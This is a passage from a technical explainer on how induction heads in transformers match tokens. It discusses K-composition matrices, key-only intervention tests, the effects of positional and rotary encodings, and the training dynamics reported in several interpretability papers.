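D's share is positive in both cases, but D draws attention away from B in one and towards B in the other. When D's diagonal is 4, the two A's have fairly high total scores, which counts towards D's share. The last column distinguishes the two cases, and its values also add up across terms. Computing it requires knowing which source is the match, which is easy on text with planted repeats.

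Cancelling terms are a realistic problem. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads attend mainly to the current token and write a negative version of it, perhaps to free up space in the residual stream. Suppose D has a diagonal of 10 and such a head contributes −10 at the same sources, so the total equals the M term. D and the head's term each have a standard deviation of 4.9, about twice M's 2.4. Their covariance shares are −0.83 and 0.83, while M's is 1. Grouping the two terms cancels their shares, but ranking individual terms by covariance would still put one of them second.

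Long texts also lower M's standard deviation, because a match affects only one or a few sources. If a text has 100 sources and M adds 10 to the match and nothing to the others, M's standard deviation is only about 1. A second term that lowers 49 of the unmatched sources by 10 has a standard deviation of 5, but it raises the attention on the match only from 99.6% to 99.8%, because most of its spread is among sources that would receive almost no attention anyway. A low rank for M on a long text is therefore weak evidence against it until we look at the matched sources separately.

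Still, spread has some predictive value. Chen and colleagues summed each component's key-side scores over all later heads, then removed that component's output from the input to later attention layers. They compared the summed scores with the resulting rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer was between 0.72 and 0.86. The removal affected queries, keys and values together, so the result supports the measure in general but doesn't test a particular key path.

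In the same paper, Chen and colleagues used a related method, tracing credit backwards from a prediction, to rank earlier heads in GPT-2 Small by their contribution to induction heads' keys. They tested it on 100 unfinished sentences that name two people and repeat one name, leaving the other to be predicted. Previous-token heads appeared in the ranking 98% of the time, with a median rank of 3. But the ranking left out first-layer heads, and including them worsened some ranks. First-layer components received high credit on every sentence, including control sentences without a repeated name.

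In a two-layer model, leaving out the first layer would leave nothing to rank, but the control still works. In the third to seventh layers of GPT-2 Small, the components that earlier interventions had linked to the task appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control sentences, while first-layer components barely changed. For an induction head, a natural control for "start A B C A" is "start E B C A", which replaces the first A with E. With an exact previous-token head, M's contribution at B should fall from 6 to 0, while a general preference for B as a source would remain.

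Franco and Crovella also found that a nonzero contribution means little by itself, because most earlier heads in GPT-2 Small write something into the directions that a later head's queries or keys read. To separate signal from background, they split the QK matrix into up to 64 rank-1 pieces and computed each piece's contribution to one particular score. They then set aside the largest group of pieces whose contributions summed to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer pieces remained, and often only two or three. The relevant pieces changed with the input, so keeping the same few directions of an induction head for every text could discard some of its matches.

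### Changing only the keys

Contributions describe how a score came about on one run. To find out whether the model relies on a term, we have to change the term and see what happens. For K-composition, the change must reach the induction head's keys without affecting its queries or values:

$$k_j' = W_K^{\text{ind}} \left( x_j - o_j + o_j' \right), \qquad q_i = W_Q^{\text{ind}} x_i, \qquad v_j = W_V^{\text{ind}} x_j .$$

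Here $o_j$ is the previous-token head's output at the source, and $o_j'$ is its replacement. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and save the first-layer outputs.
2. Run it on a second text, or average over many texts, to get the replacement.
3. Recompute the induction head's keys, scores and attention with the replacement, keeping the original queries and values.
4. Measure the change in attention to the matched source, then let the new attention produce the head's output and measure the change in loss.

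This test can check a prediction made from the weights. If the second text is "start E B C A", only the record at B changes, from A to E. The score there should fall by $M[A,A] - M[A,E]$, which is 6 in the running example. Attention to B would drop from 0.99 to 0.2, the same as every other source. If D's diagonal were 4, attention to B would drop to less than 0.01, because the two A's would receive nearly all of it. In a trained model, the predicted fall needs the usual corrections for the first head's attention weights and for layer normalisation.

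Replacing the previous-token head's output in the keys changes M and also the $R_{gh}$ terms that pair this output with the first-layer head outputs in the query. In a model with eight first-layer heads, that makes nine terms. To isolate M, we can subtract only its contribution $c^{0,\text{prev}}_{ij}$ from the scores before the softmax. If this has much less effect than replacing the head's output in the keys, the match depends on what first-layer heads add to the query.

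Elhage and colleagues used a similar idea to measure V-composition. They froze the attention patterns and rebuilt the head outputs over several runs to remove longer paths through the OV matrices. They mention that a variant could isolate K-composition. That variant would have to let the second layer's attention change, since K-composition affects the model's output only through that attention.

Setting the previous-token head's output to zero is simpler than replacing it, but it can put the keys outside the range the induction head encountered in training. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* subtracts the first layer's output separately from the second layer's queries, keys and values, and shows the risk of subtraction. Its model has two layers with one head each and was trained to read two names, one of them repeated, and output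 the other. Subtracting the first layer's output from the queries alone reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the values alone and 27% for the keys alone.

K-composition therefore mattered least in that model, even though the model has the two layers that induction requires. But an accuracy of around zero is worse than picking one of the six names at random, so subtraction must have misdirected the second head, not just removed information from it. This makes the sizes of the drops only a rough guide to what each path normally carries.

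Replacing an output with one from similar text avoids much of this. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, using GPT-2 Small and prompts ending in a number and a hyphen. Normally, the model gave other numbers a combined probability of 88.1%. Adding noise to one attention head's input lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the head an input from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. The head may have been detecting that some number was present, and the second method preserves that information. For an induction head, swapping in the record of a different previous token likewise tests the effect of the token's identity while keeping whatever all records have in common.

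### What tests on a trained induction head found

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested the induction mechanism in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts held out from training. One first-layer head attended almost entirely to the previous token, and two second-layer heads behaved like induction heads.

Their design reverses the test described above. They let the original text reach the induction heads only through the paths included in a hypothesis, and fed a different text through every other path. They recorded the absolute change in loss at each token. A score of 100% means that the loss stayed the same on every token, and 0% means that the hypothesis did no better than giving the induction heads only the different text. The table shows the results of restricting queries, keys and values separately,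 and then all three together.

| Paths carrying the original text | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding to queries and values, previous-token head to keys | 48.7% | 53.3% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| The relevant token through all first-layer heads as well | 72.6% | 55.8% | 86.2% | 48.6% |

The basic account of induction therefore explains only 28.2% of these heads' effect on ordinary text. This figure isn't M's share of the score, because the other terms were still present but came from an unrelated text and could send attention to the wrong places. It also depends on the values and on the particular texts.

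The large improvement for queries in the second row has a simple explanation. Many first-layer heads give some attention to their own position, where they write a transformed copy of the current token. If head $g$ gives its own position an average weight of $\alpha_g$, the current token reaches the induction head as $\left(I + \sum_g \alpha_g W_{OV}^g\right) W_E t_i$, not just as $W_E t_i$. The matrix that compares it with the previous-token head's record is then

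$$M' = W_E^\top \Big( I + \sum_g \alpha_g W_{OV}^g \Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

$M'$ still compares the current token with the token before the source. Its diagonal can be stronger or weaker than that of $M$, so $M$ alone can mislead about how well a head matches. Calculating both takes little compute and would be sensible whenever the queries depend on first-layer heads.

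For keys, adding the other first-layer heads' records of the previous token made little difference, partly because the second row also removed tokens further back. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that another first-layer head attended to several recent tokens. When they let queries and keys use the last few tokens through these heads, the combined score rose from 48.6% to 55.2%. This fits the $R_{gh}$ terms that match two or more tokens in a row, and the corrected composition diagram of Elhage and colleagues, in which some induction heads read from two first-layer heads.

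Much of the remaining gap came from one of the two induction heads. On tokens where induction was helpful, the expanded hypothesis left 0.219 of a possible 0.907 in loss unexplained. On tokens where copying something from earlier in the text was helpful, with or without induction, it left 0.777 of 1.444 unexplained. That head seemed to attend to tokens that tend to recur, such as "Bat" in the surname "Batiste", whatever the current token was, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call "parroting".

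Parroting requires the keys to contain information about the source token, which the earlier hypotheses had excluded. Adding the source token's paths to that head's keys, both direct and through first-layer heads, raised the combined score to 73.5%. The direct path belongs to D, but a general preference for recurring tokens would appear as high columns, not as a strong diagonal. The same head can therefore have a dominant diagonal in M even when a good part of its attention comes from D.

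*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* ran a stricter test on a two-layer model with the same number of heads, in which it also replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern with one from another text. The test recovered 79% of the average loss difference when it restricted only the keys, 51% for only the queries, 90% for only the values, and 35% for all three.

### Why a large term can have little effect

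The previous-token head's term can be large in the weights, and even on a given text, but make little difference to the model. One reason is that another head may add a similar term. Suppose two previous-token heads each add 12 to the match's score in a context of 2,048 tokens, and every other source scores 0. Removing either head lowers attention to the match from nearly 100% to 98.8%, but removing both lowers it to 0.05%. Testing one head at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. This could easily happen in the model of Singh and colleagues, where three previous-token heads could each support induction.

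The reverse test has the opposite weakness. If we kept only one of the two heads, almost all the attention would remain, and the other head would look unnecessary. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, where any majority is enough to decide the result. Their scores therefore show whether a set of paths is sufficient on the tested text, not whether it includes every path the model uses. To find redundant terms, we have to remove them together as well as separately.

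Attention can also change without affecting the loss. If "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack" in the training data, the direct path from embedding to output may predict it without induction. Another induction head may also copy the same token. Sometimes removing a match even improves a prediction. In one text used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, "Newport Folk" appeared before a second "Newport", and the original model predicted "Folk" again. The actual next word was "Jazz", so the weakened model had a lower loss there. Averaging the loss over ordinary text can hide such cases, because increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others. Attention to the matched source tests M more directly, and the loss indicates whether that attention mattered to the prediction.

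## How is positional information separated from token matching?

The formulas so far leave position out, but an induction head's score can also depend on where tokens are in the text. A head that always attends three positions back looks like an induction head whenever the match is three positions back. How a model encodes position determines which positional terms enter the score and whether M is still a single matrix.

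### Position vectors added to the residual stream

GPT-2 and the original transformer add a position vector $p_i$ to the embedding of the token at position $i$. Let $W_P$ be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The previous-token head now reads $W_E t_{j-1} + p_{j-1}$, and its OV matrix copies both parts. If the head is exact and no other first-layer head contributes, the residual stream at the source is

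$$x_j = W_E t_j + p_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_{j-1} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} p_{j-1} .$$

Pairing the current token and the current position with each of these four pieces gives eight blocks. The table omits the superscripts.

| Query side | Key side | Matrix | Attention the block can produce alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | Source token | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ (D) | Earlier copies of the current token |
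| Current token | Source position | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_P$ | Fixed positions, chosen by the current token |
| Current token | Copied token | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV} W_E$ (M) | Tokens that followed earlier copies |
| Current token | Copied position | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV} W_P$ | Fixed positions, each one after the copied position |
| Current position | Source token | $W_P^\top W_{QK} W_E$ | Particular tokens, with a preference that changes through the text |
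| Current position | Source position | $W_P^\top W_{QK} W_P$ | A fixed distance back, or fixed positions |
| Current position | Copied token | $W_P^\top W_{QK} W_{OV} W_E$ | Whatever follows particular tokens, with a preference that changes through the text |
| Current position | Copied position | $W_P^\top W_{QK} W_{OV} W_P$ | A fixed distance back, or fixed positions |

Only D and M compare two tokens. In the last block, a dominant diagonal would be useless because it would favour the source at the next position, whose predecessor is at the current position. The causal mask hides that source.

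The destination also holds a copied token and a copied position, so the query side adds another eight blocks. Muşat and colleagues index their trained weights by token and position in the same way.

The position-to-position block is the easiest to mistake for matching. In "start A B C D A", a token-to-token matrix M with 6 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere (after division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$) puts about 99% of the last A's attention on B. A position-to-position block that adds 6 to the score of the source three positions back does the same. If we insert E before the last A to get "start A B C D E A", the attention still goes to B with M, but goes to C with the positional block.

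Position vectors also affect how well the first head finds the previous token. A model with a separate vector for each position has to link $p_t$ to $p_{t-1}$ for every $t$. In the model analysed in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), the strength of that link depends on how likely the first copy of the repeated token was to appear at position $t-1$ in training. The first head's attention weight multiplies M, so a fixed M can produce a strong match at some positions and a weak one at others. With relative position encoding, the head attends to the previous token equally strongly at every position.

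### Position added only to queries and keys

The models of Elhage and colleagues use position vectors only to compute queries and keys, so these vectors never pass through an OV matrix. The induction head's score is

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK} x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j ,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ contain only token embeddings and copied tokens. The first term is the expansion into D, M and the other token matrices. The other three contain position.

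Two of the eight blocks in the table contain a copied position, and these disappear. The remaining six pair the current token or the current position with the source token, the source position or the copied token. M does not change.

Elhage and colleagues use sinusoidal position vectors, which are made of pairs such as $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$ with a different $\omega$ for each pair. Moving one position forward rotates each pair by $\omega$. If the QK matrix rotates the source's pair by $\omega$ before comparing it with the destination's, the result is

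$$\cos\big(\omega (i - j - 1)\big) ,$$

which is largest at $j = i-1$. A single pair repeats after a full turn, but several pairs with different frequencies all peak together only at the previous position. This is how the first head can find the previous token from position alone. The same calculation with another rotation gives a preference for any other distance, so an induction head's $p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$ term could imitate a match at one particular gap.

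ALiBi, another common scheme, uses no position vectors and subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to distance. As *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) explains, the part of the score that compares the two inputs doesn't depend on position, so M stays fixed. The match still has to score high enough to outweigh the penalty. With a slope of 0.05 per token, a match 200 tokens back scores 10 less than it would at the current position.

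### Rotary embeddings give one matrix per distance

Rotary embeddings split each query and key into two-dimensional pairs and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives the usual frequencies as $\theta_f = b^{-2f/d}$, where $f$ runs from 0 to $d/2 - 1$, $d$ is the head dimension and $b$ is typically 10,000. The rotations at the two positions combine into a single rotation that depends only on the distance between them. If $\Delta = i - j$ is that distance and $R_\Delta$ rotates each pair by $\theta_f \Delta$, the K-composition matrix becomes

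$$M_\Delta = W_E^\top (W_Q^{\text{ind}})^\top R_{-\Delta}\, W_K^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

The rotation comes between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so multiplying those two matrices without the rotation gives $M_0$, the matrix for distance 0. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) derives the same distance-dependent QK matrix for a single head. The direct-path matrix and the other terms in the expansion also change with distance.

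The first head's own rotation affects only where it attends. *RoVE* (2026) points out that the head's OV matrix remains a single fixed matrix. The paper proposes a variant that also rotates the values, which would add a second rotation to the chain. For an exact previous-token head, this would always be the rotation for an offset of one position.

To see what happens to the diagonal, take a single pair. Let $q = (q_1, q_2)$ be token A's query in this pair and $k = (k_1, k_2)$ the part of the key that records A. Multiplying out $q^\top R_{-\Delta}\, k$ gives

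$$(q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2) \cos(\theta \Delta) + (q_1 k_2 - q_2 k_1) \sin(\theta \Delta) = |q|\,|k| \cos(\theta \Delta - \varphi) ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle from $q$ to $k$ before rotation. Suppose $q$ and $k$ point the same way, so that $\varphi = 0$, and that the pair contributes 6 at distance 0. The table shows its contribution to $M_\Delta[A,A]$ for the fastest, the seventeenth and the slowest of the 32 pairs in a head with 64 dimensions.

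| Rotation per position (radians) | $\Delta = 0$ | $\Delta = 1$ | $\Delta = 10$ | $\Delta = 100$ | $\Delta = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.2 | −5.0 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | −5.0 |
| 0.00013 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

All three pairs look equally good in $M_0$, but only the slowest supports a match at every distance shown. $M_0$ can also understate a match. If $\varphi$ is 1 radian, the middle pair contributes 3.2 at distance 0 and 6.0 at distance 100.

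A head adds up the contributions of 32 such pairs. If a diagonal entry of 12 came equally from all of them, with every $\varphi$ equal to 0, about 3.3 would remain at distance 1,000. If it came only from the eight slowest, about 10.4 would. One should therefore compute the diagonal at several distances, including the longest ones of interest. This takes little extra work. Because $M_\Delta = (R_\Delta Q)^\top K$, we only need to rotate the 64-dimensional columns of $Q$ and then calculate ranks, margins or eigenvalues as before.

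Results for separate distances are incomplete because the softmax compares sources at all distances from the current token. Suppose the diagonal entry for A is 8 at distance 1,000, and the entry for A and C is 5 at that distance but 9 at distance 2. A passes the row test at distance 1,000, but if the source two positions back follows a C, it gets 2.7 times as much attention as the real match. A cautious margin would be the smallest diagonal entry over the distances of interest minus the largest off-diagonal entry at any distance.

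Row constants need more care as well. Without rotary embeddings, adding the same number to a whole row of M has no effect on attention. With them, that number can change with distance. If $\bar k$ is the average column of $K$, then

$$M_\Delta[a,b] = q_a^\top R_{-\Delta}\, \bar k + q_a^\top R_{-\Delta}\, (k_b - \bar k) .$$

The first term depends on the current token and the distance but not on the recorded token, so it is a positional preference. The second term contains the token matching. A key bias that the model adds before the rotation also contributes a term that depends on distance, so it no longer cancels in the softmax.

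### Which rotary pairs do trained heads use for matching?

Trained models seem to use the slow pairs for matching over long distances. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) finds that the language model Gemma 7B uses its fastest pairs for heads that attend by position, and argues that the slowest pairs suit information about meaning because distance changes them least. One Gemma head combines position and content by attending to an apostrophe only if it is the previous token. A matrix entry for this kind of match could be large at distance 1 and small at all other distances.

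*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) tested the effect of rotation by training models with and without it. Removing the fastest-rotating dimensions from the rotary models hardly changed the loss, while removing the slowest raised it greatly. The models without rotation did not show this pattern. According to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), earlier experiments on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 found a similar difference in retrieval heads, which copy needed information from earlier in the text. Masking these heads' slow dimensions sharply reduced accuracy on questions about long texts, but masking the fast ones did not.

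Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, found that in every head examined, the head's frequencies corresponded strongly to whether it responds to positions or to symbols. Limiting the frequencies available to the heads changed how well models did on purely positional and purely symbolic tasks.

None of these results measures the diagonal of $M_\Delta$, but they suggest calculating each pair's contribution to the diagonal separately, since a diagonal that comes mostly from fast pairs can't support matching at arbitrary distances. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) notes that the earlier studies of induction heads it reviews neglected the role of rotary embeddings.

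### Removing position from measured scores

When the position vectors are explicit, the blocks can be computed directly from the weights. In models that add position only to queries and keys, we can also run a simple test on real text. We freeze the first layer's attention, omit the position vectors from the induction head's queries and keys, and recompute its scores, which then come only from tokens.

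Averaging can separate positional information from content. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged the residual-stream vectors at each position over thousands of texts. Subtracting the overall mean from each of these averages gives the positional part, and whatever differs from text to text is the content part. The induction head's score then splits into four terms, which pair position or content on the query side with position or content on the key side.

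In GPT-2, the positional part is large but occupies only about 11 dimensions. It is nearly orthogonal to the average content of each text (cosine similarity about 0.05). For the induction heads that Song and Zhong plotted, the content-to-content term produced the attention to the token after the earlier copy. For heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, the position-to-position term produced the attention.

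However, the content-to-content term contains D as well as M, and Song and Zhong found that it also drives attention to identical tokens. To isolate M, we can apply the averaging to each piece of the residual stream separately. Subtracting the previous-token head's average output at each position leaves mainly the copied token, which we can pair with the current token's embedding. The first position needs separate treatment. If every text begins with the same start token, the average there contains that token's embedding, so the method mistakes token information for positional information.

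As a further check, we can average the scores themselves over texts of random tokens. Accidental matches are rare in these texts, so the average score for each pair of destination and source positions mostly reflects position. We can subtract this average from the scores on a text with a planted match, then average the remaining score at the matched source over many placements of the match.

### Why the gaps must vary

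Testing a head on repeated random tokens doesn't rule out that it prefers a fixed distance. In Olsson and colleagues' 25-token test, the token after the most recent match is always 24 positions back. A head that attended 24 positions back regardless of content would score perfectly.

A model can learn such a shortcut when its training data allow it. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied sequences made of $\ell$ random tokens, a trigger and its output token, another $\ell$ random tokens, and the trigger again, after which the model has to return the output token. The second trigger is at position $2\ell + 3$ and the answer is at $\ell + 2$, so a model can find the answer by attending to the middle of the sequence. Their simplified model receives each position's previous token as part of its input, so it needs only one attention layer.

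Kawata and colleagues show that after one large gradient step, the QK weights contain both mechanisms. One term links the position of the second trigger to the position of the answer, and the other matches the current token with the previous token at the source. With several values of $\ell$, each positional link gets support only from sequences of its own length, while every sequence strengthens the match. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of length $\ell$, the relative strength of the shortcut is

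$$\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell / \ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell / \ell} .$$

This ratio is 1 when $\ell$ is always 3, and about 0.27 when $\ell$ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8. In the first case, the trained weights strongly linked position 9 to position 5, and the match was comparatively weak. In the second, the match dominated. The ratio has to fall below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers, because the triggers share the matching signal.

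To find out which mechanism a model had learned, Kawata and colleagues moved the first trigger without changing the sequence's total length. Matching still works on such a sequence, but the shortcut returns the token in the middle, so they counted how often the model returned that token. A standard three-layer transformer with MLP layers also made fewer shortcut errors as training lengths became more varied, though the change was less sharp.

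The shortcut in this task works perfectly on training sequences with many different values of $\ell$, so it doesn't rely on a fixed distance. Varying the gap across test sequences is therefore not enough if the gap still determines where the first copy is. A better test inserts random tokens before the first "A B" and between B and the second A, with the number in each place chosen independently at random. For a rotary model, the gaps should also range from a few tokens to the longest distance of interest, since the match itself may weaken with distance.

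### Induction by passing a position

A model with position vectors in its residual stream can use the pointer-arithmetic version of induction instead of K-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* compares the two algorithms as follows.

| Step | K-composition | Position passing (Q-composition) |
|---|---|---|
| First head compares | Current position with the position one back | Current token with earlier tokens |
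| First head copies | The previous token, to B | The earlier A's position, to the second A |
| Induction head's query uses | The current token | The copied position |
| Induction head's key uses | The copied token | The source position |
| A match requires | Equal tokens | A source one position after the copied position |

In "start A B C A", the first head at position 5 attends to position 2 and copies $p_2$. The induction head's weights turn $p_2$ into a query for $p_3$ and attend to B. With sinusoidal vectors, this shift is another rotation. If "dup" marks the first head, which looks for duplicate tokens, the matrix behind the second step is

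$$S = W_P^\top (W_{OV}^{\text{dup}})^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_P ,$$

and it contributes $\sum_{m \le i} A^{\text{dup}}_{im}\, S[m,j] / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ to the score. Rows and columns of $S$ are positions, and the largest entry in row $m$ should be in column $m+1$, just right of the diagonal.

This algorithm needs no diagonal in M because the key at B doesn't need to encode A. The first layer has already matched the tokens through $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{\text{dup}} W_E$, which should have a dominant diagonal. In such a model, an induction head with a weak M may therefore still match tokens well through a different pair of weights.

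A duplicate-token head can also match the current token with itself. In the example, it might split its attention equally between positions 2 and 5, so the query would contain half of $p_2$ and half of $p_5$. The $p_5$ half points to position 6, which the causal mask hides, while the $p_2$ half still points to B. If the entries just right of $S$'s diagonal are 12 after scaling and all others are 0, B scores 6 and receives 99% of the attention.

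The head can attend to the wrong position when the current token has several earlier copies. If the copies are at positions 2 and 8, the average of $p_2$ and $p_8$ on a single slow sinusoidal pair points in the same direction as $p_5$, so the head would attend to position 6 instead of positions 3 and 9. Faster pairs are needed to distinguish the two copies' positions.

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of position passing in GPT-2. Rotary and ALiBi models, like the models of Elhage and colleagues, have no position vector for the first head to copy, so a two-layer model of these kinds can't use the algorithm as described.

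Deeper models could compute positions internally. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start token a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$, so its output there depends on the position. Song and Zhong found a positional part in the residual streams of BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and Llama 2, which uses rotary embeddings. Its size relative to the whole was about 0.3 in BLOOM and between 0.07 and 0.21 in Llama 2, compared with about 0.8 in GPT-2. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* proves that three layers can perform induction without any position encoding. These results are consistent with position passing in deep rotary models, but they don't show that any such model uses it.

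The earlier test that changes only the keys can also tell the two algorithms apart. If the induction head relies on position passing, replacing the record of A in the key at B has little effect, but replacing the copied position in the query makes the head attend elsewhere.

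## What has been found in small trained models?

Elhage and colleagues examined M in a two-layer attention-only model trained on text. Attention heads often have 64 or 128 dimensions, typically between a tenth and a hundredth of the width of the residual stream, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces and never interact. Most pairs of heads in this model did not interact. The clear exception was K-composition between the previous-token head and several second-layer heads. The corrected composition diagram shows that two of these second-layer heads also K-compose with another first-layer head.

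Those second-layer heads behaved like induction heads. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, they often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next, including pieces of names such as "Dursley" and "Potters". One famous paragraph is weak evidence, so Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads again attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token.

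They then computed two scores from each head's weights, both using the share of positive eigenvalues. One measures how well the head's OV circuit copies, and the other measures how well its QK circuit matches equal tokens, which for an induction head depends on M. On a plot of one score against the other, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner, where almost all the eigenvalues of both matrices are positive.

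### Was the test circular?

Elhage and colleagues raised this objection themselves, since they had first noticed these heads by their strong K-composition. They replied that a large term need not be positive. In the earlier two-token example, reversing the sign of the OV matrix left the composition score unchanged but turned the eigenvalue statistic from 1 into $-1$. Reversing the sign would not change the score that the faulty software computed either, because that score was also a norm. The selection also did not involve the induction heads' own OV matrices, which turned out to have positive eigenvalues too.

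A more serious limit is that the plot summarises each matrix in one number. That number can equal 1 even when no token has its largest entry on the diagonal, as with the singular and plural groups in the earlier example. The plot is therefore evidence of matching on average in one model, but it doesn't show how many of the roughly 50,000 tokens have themselves as their best match.

### A diagonal built from random embeddings

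Bietti and colleagues made the matrices much easier to read by simplifying both the data and the model. Their tokens are the 65 characters in a small collection of Shakespeare's text. Most characters in a sequence follow a bigram model, which chooses each character based on how often it follows the previous one in the collection. The exceptions are the characters that come after a few trigger characters, the special tokens from the earlier comparison of one and two layers. The character after a trigger, called its output, stays the same throughout a 256-character sequence.

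The simplified transformer has two layers with one head each. Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings, the position vectors and three of the four value and output matrices at their random starting values. They also fixed both query matrices to the identity. That left the two key matrices, the second layer's output matrix and a linear feed-forward layer to train. Because the query matrix is the identity, the second-layer key matrix plays the part of the whole QK matrix:

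$$M = W_E^\top\, W_K^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

The goal for $W_K^{\text{ind}}$ is the hand-built matrix from earlier, which pairs each embedding with the first head's remapped copy of it. A heat map of the trained M has a clear diagonal, with weaker entries for capital letters than for lowercase letters. Bietti and colleagues link this difference to frequency, since capitals are rarer in the text and the experiment chose triggers in proportion to frequency. The second layer's copying matrix has a nearly uniform diagonal because every character was equally likely to be an output.

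Random 128-dimensional embeddings of different characters overlap slightly by chance, and the resulting off-diagonal entries may exceed a weak diagonal entry. If the common letters have diagonal entries of 1, the largest accidental entry in a rare letter's row is about 0.2, by a rough calculation. A rare letter with a diagonal entry below that would often match some common letter better than itself, unless training had corrected the overlap.

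A heat map also shows only relative sizes. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* calculates the attention in a similar model where every stored association has a strength of 1. At position $t$, the first head gives the previous token a weight of $e/(e+t-1)$, which is 58% at position 3 but only 2.7% at position 100. The match at position 100 then scores about 0.027, which would barely affect the second head's attention, even though M would look like a perfect identity matrix. Bietti and colleagues point out that scaling up the two key matrices sharpens the attention.

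### Which way does the recall probe compare?

To follow M through training, Bietti and colleagues used a measure they call memory recall. For the second-layer key matrix, it is

$$R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \arg\max_{a}\, M[a,b] = b \Big\} ,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible triggers and the term in the sum is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The probe fixes a recorded token $b$ and asks which current token $a$ gives it the highest score. The maximum therefore runs down a column of M. The diagonal top-1 fraction runs along a row, with the current token fixed and the records competing.

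Only the row comparison matches a comparison that the softmax makes. Suppose M has 4 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and we add 5 to every entry in the column for "e". Whatever the current character is, the head now gives its highest scores to positions that follow an "e". The top-1 fraction drops from 100% to 1 in 65, but R stays at 100%, because adding a constant to a column doesn't change which entry in it is largest. Adding 5 to every entry in one row leaves the attention unchanged but can lower R.

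The paper's appendix writes the key matrix the other way round, with keys on the left. The same formula would then compare records for a fixed current token, as the top-1 fraction does, so the published curves could have been computed in either direction. The two versions probably agree closely in this model, because the embeddings and records are random vectors of similar length, so rows and columns contain similar noise. They could differ a lot in a text model, where some tokens have much longer embeddings than others or score far higher whatever they are compared with.

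In some runs, the triggers were the same few characters in every sequence, and the probe's set $\mathcal{S}$ contained only those characters. The induction head then responded to the training triggers but not to other repeated characters. When the triggers were random, it responded to any repeated character. M thus acquires diagonal entries for the tokens on which matching helped during training, and training on a few fixed triggers is not enough for the head to learn a general matching rule.

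### How training produces the diagonal

Bietti and colleagues found that the matrices learn in order, from the output backwards. They trained the attention matrices on trigger outputs alone, keeping some frozen for the first 300 steps. The key matrices learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had been trained, but that matrix could learn its associations by itself, while both heads still spread their attention evenly. It was easier to train the second layer's key matrix with the first layer's frozen than the other way round, and training both together worked better still.

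Their theoretical analysis uses three gradient steps to explain why. At the start, both heads attend to everything equally. The correct output character always appears in the context, whereas any other character appears only by chance. Even an average over the whole sequence therefore contains a faint signal of the right answer, and the output matrix learns to predict whichever character is attended to.

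Once it can do this, more attention to the output character's position would improve the prediction. The gradient on $W_K^{\text{ind}}$ pairs the current token's embedding with the key at that position minus the average key. Suppose the trigger first appears at position 127, its output is at position 128, and the trigger appears again at position 256. With even attention, the first head writes an average of all the records so far, so the trigger's record has a weight of $1/128$, or 0.0078, at the output's position. The record is absent before position 127 and becomes more diluted after 128, so its average weight over all 256 positions is only about 0.0028. This leaves a small positive difference of 0.005 in the term that pairs the trigger's embedding with the trigger's own record, which is a diagonal entry of M. Records of unrelated characters have no such advantage on average.

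The previous-token head forms last. When M is in place but the first head still attends evenly, the second head attends to every position from the first trigger onwards, because each contains some record of that trigger. Sharper first-layer attention to the previous position fixes this, so training starts to change the first key matrix. M can therefore have a good diagonal before the model can do induction.

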